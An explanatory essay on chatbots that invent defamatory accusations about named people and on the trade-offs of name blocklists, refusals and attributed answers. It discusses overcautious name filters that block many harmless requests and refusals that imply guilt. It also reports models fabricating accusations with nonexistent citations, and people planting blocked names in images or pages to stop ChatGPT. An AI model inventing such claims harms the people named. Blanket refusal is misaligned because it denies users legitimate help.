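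Two false stories about conservatives aren't enough to support her claim that the answers show bias against them, because they don't show how often Gemma invented similar stories about other politicians. Testing the claim would require asking the same questions about equally well-known people from both parties and counting the false accusations.

Withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio protected people from false claims by keeping the model away from casual users who might have taken it for a reference work. It also stopped developers and researchers from using Gemma on the website for other tasks. Blackburn wanted Google to go much further and shut down its models until it could control them, which would stop the false accusations but also prevent people from using the models for anything useful.

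### What refusal costs

Refusing to discuss accusations protects a corrupt minister as much as an innocent councillor. If a court has convicted the minister, the user has a good reason to ask, and a refusal sends them to whatever page they find next. Companies may still prefer to refuse because a person their chatbot falsely accuses might sue, while users hardly ever sue over a refusal.

Blocks meant for one person also affect others who share the name, because a filter that matches only the letters of a name can't tell them apart. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 chats a month mention a David Mayer, that ten concern the man the company wants to protect, and that the model would falsely accuse him in two. The filter would prevent two false accusations and stop 998 harmless answers, including a teacher's class list and a job applicant's covering letter. Reuben Binns, the academic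 whom a clickbait site misquoted, told The Wall Street Journal that engineers need ways to make shared names unique.

OpenAI allows its models to summarise or translate sensitive text that a user provides, so a reporter who pastes in a court judgment should normally get help with it. But a name filter would stop the summary at the first mention of a listed person, even if every word was accurate. Ars Technica also expected ChatGPT to be unable to use its search function to answer questions about the article on the blocked names.

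People can also use blocked names to interfere with ChatGPT. The engineer Riley Goodside put "David Mayer" in barely legible letters in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner, such as a company accused of fraud, could similarly add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from summarising it.

A refusal can suggest that someone is guilty. OpenAI recognises a similar problem with confidential instructions, where a model that refuses only when a user has guessed correctly confirms the guess. If a chatbot will say of most people that it knows of no convictions, but declines to discuss Ellison's record, a user may assume she has something to hide. Using the same wording for everyone about whom the model lacks information would reduce this risk.

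### Answers that keep the qualification

A chatbot can often do better than either repeating an accusation or refusing to discuss it. The table gives some possible responses to the question "Did Mara Ellison take bribes?", depending on what a search finds.

| What the search finds | What a good answer could contain |
|---|---|
| Nothing about bribery | No report that she did, and no guess |
| An anonymous forum thread that accuses her | No reliable support for the claim, and a mention of the thread only if the user has brought it up |
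| A charge, with the trial still to come | Who charged her and when, her response, and the fact that there is no verdict |
| A charge followed by an acquittal | The acquittal first, then the charge |
| The conviction of a Marah Ellison in another city | A clear statement that this is a different woman, or a question about which one the user means |

Attribution works best for official proceedings, where the accuser and the stage of the case are part of the public record. Attributing a forum rumour to its source is accurate but still spreads the accusation, and naming the source is usually no defence to defamation in American or English law. Leaving the rumour out is often better when it is about a private person, but omission would be a poor rule for a widely reported accusation against a head of government.

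A page that reports a charge can't contain a later verdict, so a system needs a second search to find out how the case ended. It could run that search automatically whenever it finds a charge or a lawsuit. If it found no outcome, the answer could give the date of the latest report, so that readers would not mistake an old charge for the current state of the case.

Developers can also require a source before a model states anything damaging about a named person. Even a quick automated test of whether links open would have helped Turley and Blackburn, because the false answers about them cited articles that did not exist. Checking that a real page supports the claim is much harder, as the answers about Battle and Grybniak showed. This second check would also make the chatbot slower and leave more questions unanswered.

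Some errors will get through, so people need a way to report them. OpenAI accepts requests to delete personal data or restrict its use in answers, according to The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft and Google have forms too, but a complaint doesn't guarantee much, as Jeffery Battle and the doctor in the Aachen case found.

A better channel would collect the prompt, the answer, and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. Staff would then test several wordings of the question, with and without search, and in more than one language. They would repeat the tests after each new model release, since an update can bring back an old error. The company would also tell the person what it had changed. Turley apparently never had the chance to use such a channel, and he might have preferred a corrected answer to a chatbot that could not mention his name.

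A complaint also puts the company on notice, which can later help a public figure prove actual malice. The company therefore has a reason to act quickly, and the quickest response is to add the name to a blocklist. Regulators and courts could counter this by asking the company to show both that the accusation has stopped and that the product still gives accurate answers about the person and about others with the same name.
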